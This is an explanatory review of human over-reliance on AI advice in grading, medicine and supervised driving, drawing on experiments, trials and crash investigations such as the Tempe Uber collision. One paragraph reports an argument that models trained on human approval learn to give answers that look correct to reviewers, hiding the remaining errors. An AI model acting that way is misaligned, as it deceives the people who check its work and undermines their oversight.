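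The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and the others are uncertain. The teachers were answering a survey in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real student's grade was at stake. They might check more carefully when grading their own students, although they would rarely have a list of which answers are correct.

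People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and the same tendency could affect someone looking for a reliable AI system's occasional mistakes. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who labelled medical images on a crowdsourcing platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed the cells they were looking for. Giving them feedback with a balanced mix of positive and negative examples reduced the misses. The experiment did not test people checking AI advice.

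If so, a better AI could increase over-reliance and still reduce harm. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 cases and its user catches 12 of them, so eight get through. An improved system makes five errors in 100 cases, and the user, now less alert, catches one. The share of wrong advice accepted has doubled from 40% to 80%, but the number of errors that get through has fallen from eight to four.

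Chatbots' fluent wording can also lead to over-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models present invented facts as confidently as true ones, so users may mistake fluency for accuracy. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training can make this worse. If people reward answers that look correct to them, the model learns to produce such answers, and the remaining errors are likely to be ones that reviewers miss.

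These are plausible arguments more than direct tests of wording. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) shows how closely people follow generated text. When participants asked an AI for help with a plan, 53% of the plans they submitted were more than 80% similar to its suggestion. Participants stayed closer to the suggestion when they were more confident in the AI and less confident in themselves. But the similarity score measures reliance rather than over-reliance, because copying a good plan isn't a mistake.

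Time pressure is another common explanation. Janhonen and colleagues list it, along with heavy workloads, among the causes of complacency in hospitals. Someone with 30 seconds per scan will probably check less than someone with five minutes. However, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias even when people had only one task, so competing demands can worsen the problem but are not necessary for it.

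People may also try less hard when they feel the machine shares responsibility. Skitka found that students who said the aid let them shift responsibility to it made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, even though both members of a pair could have watched the instruments. This fits the idea that people do less when they share a task, but the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve.

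Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. The study also found that pilots who felt accountable anyway double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Some pilots remembered seeing confirming signals that had not been there, which suggests that they did not always know they had failed to check.

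### When following the AI is reasonable

Following an adviser who is usually better than you is often rational, even though some of the advice will be wrong. Suppose a radiologist would get 75 of the 100 scans in the earlier example right on her own and cannot tell when the AI is wrong. Her best policy is to accept every suggestion, which gives her 80 right answers. By the usual measure, she over-relies as much as possible, since she accepts all 20 wrong suggestions. Yet she gets more scans right than Reader B, who accepted only 15 of the wrong suggestions.

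*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who combines those people's first judgement and the AI's advice as well as possible. This separates two sources of error: people may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may be unable to tell its good advice from its bad. Becoming more suspicious of the AI would not by itself help someone with the second problem.

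Combining a person's opinion with an AI's is difficult to do well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. But the same shadow on a scan can mislead both the radiologist and the software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

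The objection is weaker when a person could easily have discovered the error. Skitka's students would have scored 88 out of 100 by obeying the aid every time, and they scored 88.7. Always obeying the aid was better than working without it. But the students also had gauges and a map that they knew were always right, so they could have used the aid as a reminder and still rejected its wrong instructions.

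Whether to check depends on the probability that the advice is wrong (p), the chance that a check would reveal the error (d), the harm this would prevent (L) and the cost of checking (c). Checking is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > c

If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a check catches half of its errors, the check is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is more than 100 times the burden of checking. Another minute with a scan is easily justified when the AI might have missed a cancer, but probably not with a tweet it might have misjudged.

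This also helps separate fault from bad luck. A radiologist who signs a report without opening the scan is careless even if the software turns out to be right. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person doesn't consult available evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which a person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence. In the strong form, people give the machine unwarranted authority and fail in their duty to use their own judgement.

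If she examines the scan properly and nothing on it contradicts the software, accepting its mistake is bad luck. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. If a hospital gives her more scans than anyone could check, the hospital is mainly at fault.

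## How clinicians respond when AI advice is wrong

Most experiments on how well clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes mix wrong advice in with right advice.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

The best-known experiment of this kind is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how likely the findings are to be cancer. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

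Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The right suggestions probably helped the radiologists reach 80%, so wrong advice may have lowered their accuracy by less than the full 60 points. The radiologists also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

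A smaller study in Sánchez's review does include readings without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their additional misses with AI were errors of omission. However, the researchers had deliberately filled the test with AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

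Human advisers can mislead doctors too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, apparently from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This fits the grading experiment with Greek teachers, in which most of the error remained when the suggestion seemed to come from a colleague.

### Doctors trained in AI

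Teaching doctors how AI systems fail is an obvious remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians registered in Pakistan. All had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

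Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with altered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with altered advice.

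The loss on the three altered cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because the second group still had good advice on the other three. Consulting the AI was also optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted it, so some physicians in the second group may never have seen an error.

Wrong advice still hurt physicians' performance in the trial, despite their 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. A course in using chatbots could even make doctors more willing to rely on them. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited AI-trained physicians and tested an additional safeguard.

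Sánchez suggests why training may not be enough. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No study in the review tested this explanation directly. If it is right, doctors need time and medical knowledge to catch a chatbot's errors, and a general warning that chatbots make mistakes won't give them either.

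### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Doctors did much better in a simulation by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The mock hospital room had a working monitor, a mannequin as the patient and a member of the research team as the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

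After choosing their doses, the doctors saw a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI system but that the researchers had written. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses. The doctors could then revise their own doses, and they said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

In a study by Festor and colleagues, doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe AI recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% when it includes cases where the doctor would not have stopped the treatment but would have asked for a second opinion.

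Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch than those on the mammograms. The doctors had already chosen a dose, so they had something to compare the advice with. They knew nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively, and they had no time limit. The question about stopping the treatment also prompted them to think about danger.

Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor. They may have spotted the errors by noticing that the dose was far from their own, which would work for a huge overdose but not for a subtler mistake.

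Colleagues can weaken this check. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had meant to stop an unsafe treatment gave in and let it go ahead.

The refusals of safe advice are harder to judge because nobody knows the ideal doses for an individual patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. Some refusals may have been under-reliance and others reasonable disagreement.

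### Whether experience protects

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that experience protects clinicians against wrong AI advice. Twenty doctors training in radiology read 15 invented breast-imaging cases and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. Each case included a written description of the findings and an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was wrong in half of the cases.

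Residents in their first three years chose the right plan in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the AI rated the risk too low. Accuracy hardly changed among residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging.

The table compares these results with three other experiments. In one, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks. The AI had wrongly marked some scans as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery).

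| Experiment | What the figures compare | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 27 radiologists | Correct category, with right and then wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Breast cases, 20 residents | Correct plan, with right and then wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Brain scans, 9 readers | Falsely marked scans rated unremarkable, without and then with AI | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
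| Intensive care, 38 doctors | Unsafe advice stopped | 79% | 83% |

More experienced clinicians resisted wrong advice better in the first three experiments, but how much experience helped varied greatly. Fourth-year residents did only slightly worse when the advice was wrong, while very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy, probably because their tasks differed. Atman and colleagues' residents read findings that someone had already put into words, so anyone who knew the rules could work out the plan. The wrong risk estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, which leaves more room for doubt.

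Clinicians who interpret findings correctly can still act on wrong AI advice. In Atman and colleagues' experiment, residents sometimes chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they still followed the estimate when deciding what to do. The experiment was small, and the residents answered an online form without supervision.

In intensive care, the difference between junior and senior doctors was not statistically significant. Juniors asked for a second opinion more often than seniors (70% against 28%). If these requests count as catches, juniors caught 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors caught 91%. Junior doctors can therefore make up for inexperience by asking for help, if someone senior is available.

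Experience can also make people slower to accept good advice. Atman and colleagues note that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with a view they have already formed. This may be why the MRI radiologists in Campagner and colleagues' study usually refused the AI's corrections.

### Weighing the harm against the benefit

Planting errors in an experiment can exaggerate the harm from AI advice, but an experiment with only good advice can't detect any harm. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with only good advice. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions. They then saw or asked for advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers.

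The patient was a white man in one version of the video and a Black woman in the other. The advice helped about equally in both, raising physicians' scores from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. Physicians initially did worst on the first question, where only 12% chose the correct answer, sending the patient to the emergency department, and 62% chose a stress test within two or three days.

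These physicians were clearly willing to take advice that contradicted them. However, the study used only one case and had no group that reconsidered without AI. Goh and colleagues also found that later versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. If the physicians had received that advice, the same willingness could have led the few with the right answer to abandon it, and the majority would have had their mistake confirmed.

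Access to a good model doesn't guarantee better decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate trial, summarised by NEJM Clinician, 92 physicians worked on five cases about how to manage a patient, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better.

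A fair comparison of harm and benefit needs a system that makes its own mistakes and a record of what doctors do without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) comes closest to this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were chosen to be difficult. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctor.

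Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right slightly more often with the assistant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those 51 (56.9%). When the suggestion was wrong but hidden, doctors still reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%), so many of the matches were mistakes they would have made anyway rather than signs of over-reliance. The 16-point difference may be the effect of seeing the suggestion, but it was also not statistically significant.

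The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often such an assistant could be wrong before it did more harm than good. If q is the share of suggestions that are wrong, g the gain in accuracy from a right suggestion and h the loss from a wrong one, then:

Net effect = (1 − q) × g − q × h

When the assistant's suggestion was right, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if they could see it and 47 of 73 (64%) if they could not, a gain of about 18 percentage points. When the suggestion was wrong, seeing it lowered the share of right diagnoses by about 17 points, assuming every extra match with a wrong suggestion replaced a right diagnosis. On that assumption, and with the assistant wrong 36% of the time, seeing its suggestions raised the share of right diagnoses by about 5 points overall. That gain would disappear if the assistant were wrong about half the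 time.

This estimate is very uncertain, and it treats all errors alike. A system that is usually right can still do net harm if its rare mistakes are much worse than the ones it prevents. For example, it might prevent unnecessary tests but occasionally lead clinicians to miss a heart attack.

The benefit also seemed to depend on how hard the case was. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest quarter. Part of this contrast may be an artefact, because Cusacovich and colleagues judged difficulty by how doctors had done without the assistant. A case on which those doctors were merely unlucky would count as hard, and would then seem to improve with AI. The doctors without the assistant also had no reference tools, which made the assistant look better than it would in an ordinary clinic. One of the researchers works for the company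 that makes the assistant.

### Frequent errors and rare ones

The researchers made 30% of the main mammogram suggestions wrong, a third of the intensive-care recommendations and half of the residents' risk estimates. Sánchez notes that 30% is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Experiments need a high error rate to produce enough errors to study.

Inexperienced radiologists were about 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. If that gap stayed the same but 2% of suggestions were wrong instead of 30%, wrong suggestions would lower their overall accuracy by about 1.2 points instead of 18.

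But there is no reason to expect the gap to stay the same. Errors could be harder to catch when they are rare, because people tend to miss rare targets and get little practice at spotting them. Experiment participants have more reason to be suspicious, especially after seeing a few obvious errors. Real errors may also cluster in cases that humans find hard, such as blurred images or unusual diseases.

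Errors could also be easier to catch if they are rare. A clinician who has used a reliable system for months knows what its normal output looks like, so a strange answer may stand out. Disagreements with the system would be infrequent enough to look into properly, perhaps with a colleague. Some real errors are also absurd in ways that researchers would avoid when writing plausible wrong advice for a study.

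The AI's error rate also affects how often doctors are right to object. The intensive-care doctors stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones, so most of their objections were right. If they stopped recommendations at the same rates on a ward where only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so 97% of their objections would be mistaken. Doctors who kept finding that their objections were mistaken might object less, even when they were right.

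Test sets also often contain far more disease than a clinic sees. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how this affects radiologists with a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, the figure is well under 1%. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the cases is probably less likely to accept a wrong all-clear from an AI than one who sees cancer a few times in a thousand.

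None of the experiments described here compared frequent AI errors with rare ones, so it remains unknown whether clinicians are more or less likely to follow wrong advice when errors are rare. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, including experienced ones, but they don't provide a rate that a hospital could use to predict its own errors.

### Evidence from routine care

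The best evidence from real patients measures the overall effect of AI, including any harm from its mistakes. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If radiologists had often missed cancers because the AI had not flagged them, the AI group should have had more interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI group did no worse. Radiologists may still have followed some wrong prompts, but not often enough to cancel the benefit. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused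 harm.

Few studies have directly counted how clinicians respond to wrong advice in practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. This suggests clinicians caught most of the errors, but the finding covers one diagnosis and an older kind of software.

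A randomised trial in ordinary clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't rule out that doctors occasionally accepted a serious error, because a few such cases would hardly change the overall pattern.

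Clinicians may also fail to notice that a system is performing badly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can dismiss it correctly and still not know how many patients the system misses. Hospitals have to find that out by comparing its output with what happened to all their patients.

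NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, cited by Sánchez. A claim doesn't establish that AI caused harm or that a doctor relied on it too much. Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. Such records would also let hospitals count how often their staff catch real errors.

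## Drivers who supervise an automated car

A driver supervising an automated car at motorway speed may have only a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake, perhaps after hours in which the car made none. By contrast, a radiologist who doubts her software can usually stop and look again.

### Why watching is harder than driving

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft long before it arose in cars. Designers who think human operators are unreliable try to replace them, but leave them the tasks that automation can't do. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and people are bad at both.

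Watching is difficult because it requires vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use and control requires an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge notes that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver has no such preparation. Takeovers also tend to happen in unusual situations, which require more skill than normal operation.

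The half-hour figure doesn't apply directly to cars, since a driver has more to look at on a road than an operator has on a control panel. But a supervising driver also watches for the car's mistakes, which are rare in a good system. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

### Constant supervision and readiness to take over

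A driver at SAE Level 2 has to supervise constantly, while one at Level 3 only has to be ready for a takeover request. UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, keeps responsibility with the driver.

A Level 2 driver has to notice a problem and may miss it. A Level 3 driver gets a warning but may know almost nothing about the surrounding traffic when it comes. If a Level 3 system doesn't detect that it has reached its limits, it won't issue a takeover request, and probably nobody will be watching the road.

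*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for cars that keep themselves in lane without supervision. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

When the car needs the driver back, it issues a takeover request, which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins its own stopping manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. At a constant 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, it would cover this distance in the meantime:

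36.1 m/s × 10 s ≈ 361 m

The regulation aims for braking no harder than 4 m/s² during the stopping manoeuvre. At that rate, the car needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop:

(36.1 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 4 m/s²) ≈ 163 m

The whole sequence therefore takes about 19 seconds and 524 metres, unless the car slows down during the first ten seconds, which the regulation permits.

Drivers sometimes have less than ten seconds to take over. For a foreseeable event such as a motorway exit, the system must ask early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event such as missing lane markings, it asks when it detects the problem. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately. The system must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, so preventing a crash doesn't depend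 on the driver alone.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and, at most 15 seconds later, issues a takeover request. These signs can show that the driver is awake, but not that they have noticed a lorry in the next lane.

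### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Most drivers start steering or braking within ten seconds when taking over from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 papers, cites an analysis of 520 measurements of takeover time, which averaged 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

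Traffic can affect a driver's response time more than what the driver was doing before. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density.

A time limit for taking over has to allow for the slowest drivers, and an average doesn't show how long they take. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite a study of non-urgent takeovers in which times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Under Regulation 157, a car travelling at 130 km/h could already have stopped by the time a driver who needed 25.7 seconds took over.

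Drivers can take over quickly but still handle the situation badly. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. A driver can do either before understanding the situation. When drivers have little time to take over, they tend to respond faster but control the car worse. Very long time limits bring little further improvement, and drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

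Much of this evidence comes from simulator studies, which often give drivers less time to take over than the regulation does. In a Delft experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request to take over came seven seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead. Simulator drivers also know they can't be hurt, and they expect to have to take over at some point.

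Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Their safety measure was time to collision:

Time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. In 78.5% of cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

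Drivers probably took over because the gap was already shrinking, and at a constant closing speed, time to collision falls by one second every second until someone brakes. The result therefore doesn't mean that the takeovers made driving more dangerous. It does show that danger often continues to grow after the driver has control, so a system that withdraws all help at that moment does so too early.

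### Attention on real roads

Two month-long studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, suggest that many Level 2 drivers don't watch the road as they should. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the institute reports that using Volvo's Pilot Assist was linked to more distraction in all three groups of drivers. Electronics360 reports that there were 29 volunteers, and that their activities included eating, grooming and using electronic devices.

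Drivers may become more distracted as they get used to partial automation. According to *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, earlier volunteers became more distracted with Pilot Assist only later in the four-week period, while one of the newer groups became more distracted immediately. However, drivers could choose when to use the system, and they may have used it on easy stretches of road where they would have been less attentive anyway.

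The other study followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they drove more than 19,300 km with it and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

Autopilot at the time checked attention only through a sensor that measured force on the wheel. A nudge counted as attention even if the driver was looking at a phone. About half the warnings came while drivers had one hand on the wheel, so the sensor did not reliably detect even their hands. Drivers were learning to stop the warnings without necessarily learning to supervise the car.

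### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software did all the driving on a fixed route, and an employee in the driver's seat supervised it. She had to monitor the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, report unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. Until the previous autumn, Uber had split this work between two people.

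The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On this trip, her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had a camera facing her but rarely checked its recordings.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | The software detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
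| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier movements at each change |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded as the software began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 63 km/h when it hit the woman. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

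Uber had deliberately limited what the software could do in an emergency. The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking after false alarms and give the operator time to act. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a crash after the delay, the software would not brake that hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with the Volvo system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

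The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding, so supervision could have prevented the crash. The alert came too late to prevent it. The car was by then less than four metres from the pedestrian, and even in the fastest study in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers took an average of 0.69 seconds to respond.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. The operator chose to stream a show, which broke company rules, but Uber had already caught 18 other operators violating its phone policy in less than a year, even though it checked infrequently. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that some operators would not watch the road, and blaming only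 the operator in this crash would ignore that.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Similar problems have appeared in cars sold to the public. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, killing three people in total. Collision Repair Mag reports that neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered just before impact.

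The NTSB found that over-reliance on automation contributed to both crashes. Ford's monitoring system was supposed to detect distraction but missed glances away from the road, according to CNN (2026). The Philadelphia driver was also intoxicated and using a phone. The NTSB recommended better driver monitoring, federal performance standards, and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which the driver must supervise despite its name, is also under investigation. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas, though this does not mean it has found them defective. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) says the evaluation followed reports of cars running red lights and entering oncoming lanes.

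A supervisor can also cause a crash by intervening. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode the automated system. The finding doesn't explain why the driver pressed it. Early reports had linked the crash to driver assistance, which shows why investigators need the car's data to determine whether the human or the software failed.

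### Better monitoring or no supervisor

The NTSB and IIHS both favour better monitoring of drivers. A camera that follows the driver's eyes can detect distraction that a steering-wheel sensor misses. IIHS gives a car's safeguards a good rating only if they include a robust way of detecting when the driver's attention wanders. Monitoring can also help quickly, because many Level 2 cars are already on the road.

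A camera that monitors the driver can measure only where they are looking. Bainbridge's operators could write down numbers without taking them in, and a driver can face the road without following what is happening on it. Better monitoring would probably have caught the Tempe operator, who looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, but it would be less likely to catch a driver who is daydreaming.

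Giving drivers more to do is another way to keep them engaged. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. In an IIHS survey on shared steering, drivers with such systems were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey only covered what drivers said they would do, so it doesn't establish that they crash less.

Critics of supervision object that all these measures try to make people better at a task that doesn't suit them. Crash data give this objection some support. *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes* reports that researchers found no convincing safety benefit from partial automation, though the cars studied were five to eleven years old and newer systems may do better.

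There is also a case for keeping the human driver. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers too often treat variable human behaviour as a liability, although most safety measures depend on people's ability to adapt. Drivers intervene when they dislike what the car is doing. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged.

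A supervising driver's value depends on how many failures they catch. Suppose an automated car would crash once every 100,000 km if nobody intervened. A driver who prevents 99% of those crashes reduces the rate to one every 10 million km, so the software would have to become 100 times safer to match that rate without a driver. If the driver prevents only 90%, it would have to become ten times safer. Poor supervision therefore strengthens the case for removing the driver, but the software would still have to improve a great deal first.

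Manufacturers can stop relying on supervisors to intervene within a split second. Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. After the Tempe crash, Uber made three changes that didn't require the operator to be more attentive. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, phased out the one-second delay, and allowed its software to brake even when braking would only soften an impact.

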